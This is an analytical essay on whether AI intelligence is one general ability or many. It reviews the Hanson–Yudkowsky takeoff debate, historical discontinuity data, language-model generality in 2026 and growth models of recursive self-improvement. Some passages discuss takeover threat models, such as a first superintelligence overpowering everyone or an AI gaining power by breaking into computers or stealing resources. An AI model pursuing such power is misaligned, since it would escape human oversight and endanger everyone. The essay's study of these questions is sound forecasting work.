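Hanson points out that better software helps people write better software outside the project that made it, as well as inside. A project could keep its improvements secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for more research. In his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended around 1994, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture (the overall design of a system) do hugely better than another, and he found that getting many details right mattered far more.

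He illustrates what he sees as Bostrom's mistake with an analogy. Someone in the year 1000 might have heard that something powerful called "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. They might then have pictured a blacksmith inventing an industry, forging it and waving it about in the town square until everyone bowed down. But industry took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places, so no single blacksmith could have made or controlled it.

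The weakest step in Hanson's argument is from a system having thousands of modules to each one needing separate improvement. A single learning algorithm can produce many modules. If one area of a brain learns from sounds and another from pictures, they will end up doing different jobs, and damage to one may leave the other intact, even though both learned in the same way. In the example, a project that found a better learning algorithm could retrain all 3,000 modules with it. Finding that algorithm might be very hard, but the project would have to do it only once.

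Hanson anticipates this reply. He says that to be much better at learning in general, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether learning is one skill or hundreds. Hanson's own experience ended long before researchers trained large neural networks on many kinds of data at once, so it is limited evidence on this question, and the record of AI since then is better evidence.

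Even an AI with a single learning algorithm would need something to learn from, so the range of its abilities would depend on how much it could find out for itself as well as how well it learned.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In two exchanges with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of anything. In the first, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but where they combined every environment into one score, Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, because a tactic that is clever for a basketball team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose.

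He therefore expects "better and better gadgets" rather than an all-powerful algorithm. Engineers will try to build the best possible driver, translator or predictor of protein shapes, and he sees no reason to care whether the best driver would also make a good babysitter.

But having many goals doesn't require many mechanisms. A basketball player who wanted to lose would use the same eyesight, planning and knowledge of the game as one who wanted to win. To show that there are many intelligences, Pinker would need to show that different goals require different mechanisms, and his definition doesn't do that.

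Aaronson admits that he can't define general intelligence, but says he can describe something that almost anyone would call superintelligent. His example is an AI that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did, only a thousand times faster. It would do a year of Einstein's thinking in less than nine hours, so given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a kind of computation, such an AI is possible in principle, because a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron.

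Pinker replies that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, and gives as examples his views on quantum physics and his call for a world government to prevent war. Pinker also doubts that speed would help much with science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If every extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search a thousand times faster gets only about ten bits further. He says what matters is knowing where to look, which depends on the quality of the intelligence.

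Aaronson rightly answers that the simulated Einstein already knows where to look, because it has all of Einstein's talent before it is made a thousand times faster. Pinker's stronger point, which MIRI also concedes, is that experiments would still take time, however fast the simulation thinks.

Aaronson's example shows that we can talk sensibly about superintelligence without a definition or a scale, but not that intelligence is one ability. To make his imagined AI surpass humanity at everything, he adds fast copies of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself. The result is a large team of specialists, which is compatible with Pinker's view that a mind is a set of mechanisms with different uses.

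In the second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the writer Sarah Constantin asked why a machine couldn't have much more g, since Pinker defends g as a measure of differences among people. Pinker answered that g is like a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may tend to have good suspension and sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a supercar by extrapolating the rating. He added that if high scores on IQ tests were enough, machines would have been superintelligent since the 1970s, when simple programs could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

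He compares "superintelligence" to Superman's superpowers. Anyone can list and would recognise these powers, and we have machines that fly or see with X-rays. But each machine uses its own technology, and no single thing called "superpower" produces all the powers.

Aaronson replies by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told that a computer will play music, do difficult calculations, keep a calendar and let people talk to their friends. The sceptic asks why anyone would expect one machine to do such different things. Although each job was hard, the sceptic would be wrong to conclude that no such machine could exist.

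The computer is a good answer to Pinker, but it also supports part of his case. One kind of machine can run all kinds of software, and a faster chip speeds up almost every program. But programmers had to write separate software for playing music and keeping a calendar, and much of that software took years of work. A machine can be completely general and still need a separate effort for every skill, unless it can write or learn the software by itself.

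Pinker gives driving as an example of a task that needed its own effort, and he would have expected AI to master it years before 2022. He wrote that AI had succeeded because engineers had worked on particular problems, and that "everything" would mean doing that over and over. Aaronson thinks this is mostly a disagreement about how long it will take. He sees no reason to think human brains are close to the limit of what is possible, since the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted their size, and nothing in our ancestors' lives rewarded skill at algebraic number theory.

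### One ability and one leader

Whether one ability underlies intelligence and whether one project could race ahead of the world are separate questions. Hanson's post runs them together when he says that intelligence has "no one place to improve it" and concludes that no project could get far ahead. Any combination of answers is possible:

| | One project races ahead | Many projects advance together |
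|---|---|---|
| One ability to improve | A project finds a simple core of intelligence and uses it before anyone else can | The discovery spreads quickly |
| Many abilities to improve | A project has enough AI workers and computing power to improve thousands of skills by itself | Innovations come from everywhere, as Hanson expects |

Even if intelligence were a single ability, one group wouldn't necessarily end up far ahead of the rest. The steam engine powered mines, mills and railways, so improving it could help many industries at once. James Watt held a patent on his design until 1800, but his firm didn't take over the economy. If the core of intelligence were simple, it might also be easy to steal or rediscover. Byrnes expects that once people know how to build the brain-like AI he describes, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train one. He still expects the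 first superintelligence to be able to overpower everyone else if it chooses, because of how quickly it would arrive and act. A competitor a year behind would be too late if the leap to superintelligence took a few weeks, but not if it took five years.

A project also wouldn't need a single general ability to get ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the start of a local takeoff, in which a small team finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture and uses it to make more progress quickly. In a 2017 post, Hanson gives the timescale as hours to months and adds that the AI must become more effective than the rest of the world combined at one or more key tasks. Such a task could be innovation across many fields or stealing resources. An AI that was superhuman at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else might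 therefore gain a great deal of power without being generally intelligent.

A project might also win by having far more workers. In the earlier example, improving 3,000 modules took 30,000 person-years. The 10 million digital workers in 80,000 Hours' scenario could supply that much labour in about 26 hours if each did as much as one person. The real work would take longer because the workers would need data and would have to wait for experiments. They would also need chips to run on, and competitors with just as many chips could do the same work at the same time. Hanson's conclusion that nobody would race ahead would then hold, but every project would be improving thousands of abilities faster than any human organisation could.

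## Has progress in AI been narrow or general?

Hanson's argument from modules is about the structure of minds, but he also argues from history. Technologies have nearly always advanced through many improvements, each useful in a limited area and soon available to others, and he thinks AI has advanced in the same way. A sudden gain in general ability inside a single project would break that pattern, so predicting one requires unusually good evidence.

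In a 2023 article, *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson writes that three things are each quite rare:

- very "lumpy" advances (his word for progress that comes in a few big steps instead of many small ones)
- technologies that improve abilities broadly
- powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time.

The takeoff scenario he criticises combines all three with an AI whose goals change radically as it grows. He gives this scenario much less than a 1% chance.

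Even if generality, large size and secrecy are each rare among innovations, that is weak evidence about how rarely they occur together, because they may well be correlated. A method that improved nearly every ability would be a big step for that reason alone, and whoever found it would have a strong motive to keep it secret. The atomic bomb, for example, was both a huge jump and a closely guarded secret. If each feature appeared in one innovation out of twenty, all three would appear together in one out of 8,000 if they were independent, but more often if they tended to go together.

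Narrow progress is easy to confuse with gradual progress, so we should check for each separately. Electric motors improved gradually over many decades and ended up in almost every kind of machine. Progress in AI could likewise be both gradual and general.

### Which past should count?

One way to predict how something new will go is to look at how similar things have gone. Forecasters call these a reference class. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree about much of the history but disagree about which parts of it resemble AI.

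Hanson compares AI with other tools. He opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improved versions to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. He was right about where computing was going and years ahead of nearly everyone. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools don't seem to have made his own team radically productive, even at improving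 tools. Hanson's explanation in Hanson and Yudkowsky is that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky compares AI with the appearance of animal brains and human brains, and thinks even farming was too small a change to be a good comparison. He puts the most weight on how quickly the output of one round of improvement feeds into the next, which he thinks explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, didn't. A mouse makes a programmer a little quicker without changing the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes the system that does the designing.

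Hanson distrusts comparisons like this because he thinks people can't tell a theory that really accounts for the past from one they have unconsciously fitted to it, as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* explains. He therefore wants to rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions, as some economic ideas have but Yudkowsky's comparison with brains has not.

But Hanson's account of history includes some very large steps. In *While I've written on this many times before*, a 2023 restatement of his position, he accepts that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably came from a single underlying innovation, though he argues that these were the three biggest innovations in human history and that large parts of the world grew together each time. In 2008 he also mentioned the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all others. He thinks later revolutions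 were more even mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

If AI belongs with those three revolutions, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20%, that the next one will be local. Adding the origin of life as a local case raises the chance to (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 33%. Three or four cases are too few to make either figure reliable. Still, both are far higher than the chance we would get by treating AI as an ordinary product, so most of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class.

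### How often technology jumps

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to count the sudden jumps in 38 technological trends (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). They measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far. If a record had been rising by a metre a year and then rose by 150 metres at once, the jump would be worth about 150 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departs from the past trend.

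Ten events produced large, robust jumps. The biggest probably came from the first nuclear weapon. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times.

About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. The researchers chose many of the trends because they expected to find jumps in them, so a third is too high for technology in general. A second survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Most progress is gradual, as Hanson believes, but big jumps are common enough that we can't dismiss a takeoff just because it would require one.

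The ten events also included a pyramid, a ship, a bridge and a gun, and none of them made people better at most things. This fits Hanson's view that broad improvements are rare, but the study was unlikely to find one because each trend tracked a single quantity, such as the length of the longest bridge. Some of the jumps were narrow even within that single quantity. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was faster than a ship only for messages under about 1,400 words.

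Gradual improvement can also cause a jump when something is useless below a certain level. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. When one finally did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ships. A LessWrong discussion, *Is there a name for the theory that there will be fast takeoff*, describes how something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a hundred jobs each require a level of reliability somewhere between 95% and 99%. An AI that starts at 80% and gains a point a month can't do any of them for the first 15 months, but four months later it can do them all. Employers would see a sudden general gain, though the AI's reliability had risen steadily.

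The study included only two AI trends, and neither had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that started the current boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in labelling images.

### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky has argued that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person. If so, an AI that improved at a steady rate would spend a long time below human level and then pass the whole human range almost at once.

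In most of the fields that AI Impacts studied, this didn't happen. Machines took over thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts, according to AI Impacts (2020). Go also took over thirty years. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were already better than beginners by 1987 and passed the best player in 2017. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level. Automated systems for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images, started just below expert level and still needed about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

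AI crossed the human performance range much faster in labelling photographs. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people took the test, and the median person got 19% of the images wrong. AlexNet got 15.3% wrong in 2012. In 2015, a newer network got 4.5% wrong, slightly better than a trained person's 5.1%.

These records probably exaggerate how long a typical crossing takes. People hold contests between humans and machines when the two are fairly evenly matched, so good data tends to come from fields where they stayed evenly matched for years. There is no similar record of how long calculators took to overtake people at long division. The older cases also come from a time of much slower computers and smaller research budgets. Recent crossings have been faster. For example, AI went from almost nothing to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3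 in six months.

The slow cases are good evidence that the human range is wide, at least in games, and that AI doesn't necessarily pass through it quickly. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that speeds up its own development, because people did nearly all the work of improving these systems.

### From Cyc to AlphaGo Zero

For much of its history, AI was narrow. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s contained rules that programmers had collected from specialists, and each system did one job, such as suggesting treatments for blood infections. Programmers couldn't turn a system for diagnosing infections into one for finding oil without a new set of rules.

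Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried to reach general intelligence by the same method. Its staff have entered facts about the world by hand for decades, and the company now claims to have 25 million. In 2008 Hanson thought this was promising. He agreed with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it was nearly worthless. He suggested replacing all the English words in a program with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but Cyc would have little left except some simple mathematics. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and its failure is evidence against the idea of building a general system by adding one piece of knowledge at a time.

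Deep Blue was no more general than Cyc, although it worked far better. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* notes that in computer chess, brute-force search on special hardware beat methods based on human knowledge. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its success fits Hanson's picture of big gains in limited areas.

AlphaGo Zero revived the dispute in 2017. It had learned without any human games, it used one neural network where the original AlphaGo had two, and it was the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side on several points:

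- People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind improved the program by throwing all of it away.
- One laboratory got far ahead without buying parts from a large market of specialised suppliers.
- Go programs went from no real chance against professionals to far beyond them in about two years, with no recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI. But he argued that if progress is slow and piecemeal even for systems with human-like generality, a system without it shouldn't have improved as fast as AlphaGo did. He added that he would have lost money betting against such rapid gains.

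Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks in a wide range of fields. Examples include sorting algorithms and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. He had never denied that narrow tools could improve quickly. He thought the best evidence would come from how complex the broadest systems turned out to be.

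Yudkowsky complained on a podcast that this left no way to prove Hanson wrong before the world ended. In 2018 Hanson, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, offered two ways. One big advance should hardly change our estimate of how often big advances happen, just as one big earthquake shouldn't, but two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also suggested looking at citations. In most fields of science, once you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field, the numbers follow nearly the same curve. If big advances were unusually common in machine learning, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected that they didn't. (He later added that citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field instead of the size of the advance, in which case the test wouldn't work.)

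Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was narrow. DeepMind soon used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, so the method was fairly general, but each game needed a separately trained network. Self-play alone wasn't enough for DeepMind's later StarCraft program, which first had to learn from human games.

### Language models and the bitter lesson

Language models are general in a way that AlphaGo Zero wasn't, because a single trained network can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Yudkowsky later argued that they settled the question. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him recalling that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected every domain to need its own training. He adds that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had predicted.

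The review's search of the debate text did not find the prediction that Yudkowsky remembers making. It did find his argument that an AI with human-like skill at biological research would also be able to learn many other jobs. That is a prediction about breadth, but not about simple designs, so GPT-3 doesn't show that Yudkowsky foresaw language models. GPT-3 is still evidence against Hanson's view that broad ability requires thousands of separately improved modules, because nobody would have expected GPT-3 from that view.

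The computer scientist Rich Sutton offered a more general explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes its main claim, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods with far more computing power eventually do better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

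Sutton's lesson supports both sides. It contradicts the idea that AI must advance through special knowledge of each field. But Sutton also attributes progress to computing power, which gets cheaper gradually and which anyone with the money can buy. Hanson had argued in the debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously.

Anna Rogers, who studies language technology, doubts that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Their designers didn't write rules of grammar into them, but trained them on an enormous amount of human writing. A Go program can produce as much experience as it needs by playing, whereas this text had to be written by people who knew something. Rogers therefore argues that scaling up language models has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. She also points out that researchers now select training data to raise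 scores on particular benchmarks, and compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

This is a good argument about facts. A model can generate a million practice summaries, but it can't find out what happened in yesterday's election that way. The argument applies much less to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers that no person has written. Rogers allows for this by limiting her claim to subjects where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn.

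Her argument also supports Hanson's long-held view that the accumulated content of human civilisation matters more than clever design. Language models became general largely by absorbing that content.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through the debate in 2023 and scored the predictions that events had tested by then:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer by 2023 |
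|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or computer copies of human brains come first? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI systems be able to share what they had learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs became standard | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Did progress depend more on algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power | Hanson |
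| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Mostly not, with the right design | Yes | Unclear |

The clearest mistake was Yudkowsky's view of computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's, and that one from 1996 might too. But AlexNet succeeded largely because graphics chips let its creators train a much bigger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months.

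Sharing between AI systems has also turned out to be easy. Researchers can adapt a language model to handle images, and they can sometimes combine two versions of a model by averaging their parameters. Yudkowsky had expected two AIs to store their thoughts in what were effectively different languages.

The review concludes, from a small number of predictions, that Hanson did a little better overall. It credits his habit of relying on economic ideas that had worked before. That habit helped him predict how designs would converge and spread, but it misled him about timing. In 2017, Hanson estimated from past rates of progress that AI with abilities as broad as the world economy might take centuries. AI hasn't reached that level, but progress over the past decade has been much faster than his estimate implied.

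The questions Hanson clearly won were about how much hardware AI would need and how widely improvements would spread, not whether AI would be narrow. Those questions matter for how fast a takeoff would be and whether one project could get far ahead.

### One model or many services?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, outlined in 2019 how AI could come to do everything without any single system being general. His report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Hanson (2019) quotes at length in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, describes a large collection of AI services that would each do a limited job but together amount to a superintelligence. One might translate, another might plan a route, and others might design, test and upgrade new services. Separate companies could supply many of them.

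Drexler's main distinction is between doing a task and learning to do it. A person does both, so we tend to assume a very capable AI would too, but in his picture some services develop new AI systems and others use them. AI would still speed up the development of AI, but no individual system would improve itself.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected services to come first but general systems to overtake them. He argued that in computer vision and language, training one network to do a whole job had worked better than designing separate parts and joining them. Other critics thought that if many services needed similar abilities, combining the services would be more efficient. Hanson compared this to the old belief that capitalism would end with a few firms running everything. Economists have found that firms do better making some things themselves and buying others, and he expected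 AI systems to have plenty of internal divisions too.

The critics have been right about the leading products so far. In 2019, companies mostly offered translation, image recognition and speech recognition as separate systems, and today one model can do all three. Drexler's distinction between learning and doing has held up better, because developers still do most of a model's training before they release it.

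### Breadth in 2026

Within six months of 2026, models in Anthropic's Claude family did three things that would normally take three different kinds of expert:

- **Cryptography.** In July Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.
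- **Software.** The same month Jarred Sumner described, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, how Claude had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.
- **Mathematics.** On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal Claude model found one that doesn't.

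These jobs didn't need separate systems, whereas Hanson's picture would suggest one for each, probably from different companies. The mathematical result also can't have been copied, because nobody had solved the problem before.

But all three jobs consist of working with symbols, and a computer can do much of the checking. Proof-checking software confirmed the mathematics, and programmers can test a translated program against the original. Success at these jobs is therefore only modest evidence that AI can do work such as running a hospital, where results take months to arrive and people disagree about which results are good.

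Training methods are also less general than the models they produce. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng explains that the first big gains came from training on the public web, which covers a huge range of topics. After using nearly all of it, developers had to work harder for each improvement. To make a model good at a niche in finance, they may have to find or create a lot of data about it, then clean that data. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated websites where it can practise. People learn such things from far less text and practice.

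The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a stronger conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He argues that if AI were close to learning on the job as people do, there would be little point in paying a chain of suppliers to teach it Excel in advance. This spending is reasonable evidence that models at the end of 2025 didn't learn like people, but weaker evidence that their skills are separate. A company might also pay to teach a skill in advance because it wants to sell the product this year.

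Several developers have also stayed close together, as Hanson would expect. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon third. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, such as the one that settled the invariant subspace problem, so a company could be further ahead than its ranking shows. But if one company had made a discovery that put it years ahead, we would expect its products to move well ahead of its competitors' eventually, and so far no company's have.

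### What is left of the claim

Expert systems and Deep Blue were advances in limited areas, but the leading models have improved across a wide range of skills. Much of their recent improvement still seems to have come from separate work on individual skills, though this is hard to judge from outside because only the developers know how much training on one skill has helped with the others.

Hanson's claim that progress comes in many steps has held up much better. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful every month for years, though an update adds that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Language models are arguably one big advance and AlphaGo Zero may be another, so Hanson could count them as the two in a row that he said would be stronger evidence against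 him. But developers took years to turn the first language models into today's systems, and competitors followed closely throughout. His claim that improvements spread has also held up, at least for products the public can use.

Neither of these surviving claims rules out a fast takeoff, because small steps can come quickly. A thousand improvements that each make training AI 1% more efficient would together make it about 21,000 times as efficient (1.01^1000). People finding a hundred improvements a year would need ten years to find them all, while AI systems finding a hundred a week would need ten weeks, provided they could run the experiments that fast. The historical record mostly shows how quickly people find improvements, so it is a poor guide to how quickly AI systems would.

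## Does the argument still work without a single measure of intelligence?

People who expect a fast takeoff can restate their argument so that it doesn't require an agreed measure of intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander treats intelligence as a loose bundle of abilities that usually go together. Chalmers's argument requires only one ability that improves itself and raises other abilities with it. Some recent economic models use the amount of research labour instead of intelligence.

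### A bundle of abilities

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Alexander argues that an intelligence explosion can make sense even if intelligence is an ordinary fuzzy concept rather than a pure essence separate from particular skills. He compares it to strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. Someone who is better than another person at one of these is nearly always better at the rest, so one word can cover them all. The word is less useful when each person is better at something different. If Arnold Schwarzenegger can lift more than Tyson but would lose to him at boxing, we can't say which of them is stronger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than any toddler, but we can't say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

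Alexander argues that intelligence is about as coherent a concept as strength. Scores on the verbal and math parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the grip strengths of people's two hands.

He then imagines a box of steroids with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become even stronger, so a "strength explosion" is a coherent idea, even though strength is a fuzzy concept. He thinks people have already had intelligence explosions of this kind. For example, they became clever enough to invent writing, which let them teach one another much more.

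But opening the box of steroids takes only a strong grip, while the steroids strengthen every muscle. If the box held a hand exerciser, whoever opened it would gain only a better grip. So a defender of the takeoff argument has to say what would give an AI a similarly broad gain. Alexander's answer is computing power and training data, which make neural networks better at a wide range of tasks. An AI that was better than people at designing chips could make bigger networks possible, and those networks would be better at most things.

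Opening a single box would not amount to an explosion. Suppose there is a long row of boxes, each needing 10% more strength to open than the last. If the dose in each box adds 15% to your strength, you can open them all, but if it adds only 5%, you will get stuck at the second box. Alexander says he has shown only that an intelligence explosion is coherent, not that one will happen.

Critics reply that abilities go together in people because people have much the same design, and that abilities need not go together in AI systems. Someone who knows the rules of football well has usually played it. In 2023, GPT-4 could have done well in a written exam on football, but it could not kick a ball. It made little sense to ask whether a language model was more intelligent than a self-driving car.

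This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because single models have taken over many jobs that once needed separate systems, and benchmark scores show a strong general factor. The argument also doesn't depend on correlations between scores, because it can use a list of abilities instead of one number. Suppose an AI is good at programming, designing experiments and interpreting the results. If improvements in these abilities let it build a successor that is better at all three, the process can repeat without anyone combining them into a single measure.

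The rejoinder is right, but it means the argument needs another step. If intelligence were a single quantity, an increase in it would raise every ability. With a list of abilities, proponents also have to explain how those outside the loop, such as negotiating or running a hospital, would rise along with the three inside it.

### One ability that improves itself

Chalmers's 2010 paper contains a version of the argument that makes this requirement explicit. It has three premises:

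1. Some ability amplifies itself. A system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it.
2. People will create a system that has more of this ability than they do.
3. As this ability rises, other abilities that we care about rise too.

If all three are true and nothing prevents it, each system creates a better one and the other abilities improve too. The argument doesn't use the word "intelligence." The obvious candidate for the self-amplifying ability is skill at designing AI.

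Thorstad agrees that Chalmers can replace intelligence with another term, but thinks this weakens Chalmers's evidence for his first premise. If the ability in question is design, the example of Turing and his computer works only if the computer was good at design, and it's doubtful that it could design anything. Thorstad adds that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence that the pattern would last through many generations. Chalmers's defenders have better examples today, since AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building AI, but Thorstad's doubt about whether the pattern would last is harder to answer.

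The third premise now does the work that the word "intelligence" used to do. Suppose skill at designing AI doubles ten times, so that it ends up 1,024 times as high as it started. What happens to another ability, such as skill at medicine, depends on how closely it is tied to design:

| Gain in medicine for each doubling of design skill | Skill at medicine after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,024 times as high |
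| 41% | 32 times as high |
| 7% | Twice as high |
| None | Unchanged |

The exact multiples depend on how one measures each skill, but whichever measure one uses, the same explosion in design skill could transform medicine or barely affect it.

The two skills have risen together so far, but developers have been working on both, so this doesn't show that they will continue to rise together. An AI that concentrated on making its successors better at AI research might produce a very different pattern.

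### Counting research labour

Economists can model the feedback loop without measuring intelligence. Ord explains a version that Davidson and colleagues published in 2026. The model starts at the point when AI can already do research and development as well as a person. In it, A stands for the AI's computational efficiency, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power.

The model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

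dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for how productive researchers are.
- λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast.
- β is above 0 and allows for good ideas becoming harder to find.

If the researchers are people, A can't even grow exponentially unless their number keeps rising. But if AIs do the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by how efficiently the AIs use it:

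L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if r is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β. This requires the extra labour from each efficiency gain to more than make up for the next gain being harder to find.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The outcome then depends on β:

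| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent (1 + λ − β) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 3.5 years |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| In the long run | Infinite after 7.7 years | Slower and slower growth |

Even the explosive case isn't fast here, since a thousandfold gain takes almost six years. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, the same gain would take less than six months. The exponent determines whether growth speeds up, but how soon large gains arrive also depends on the starting speed.

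Efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence. If new software does the same work with half the computing power, it is twice as efficient, however we define intelligence. To measure this, we only need to recognise when two systems perform equally well, not how much better one is than another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It reports that the amount needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

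The drawback is that A could grow a thousandfold, producing far more AI researchers, without any AI becoming more capable. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says we still need a model of an actual intelligence explosion. He thinks the labour model may be a lower bound, because AIs could also make their successors more intelligent.

### What the estimates show

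Whether growth explodes depends on whether the ratio λ/β is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate this ratio from historical data. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

They collect estimates of both. The number of staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole triples every year, the published estimates of efficiency gains imply very different ratios:

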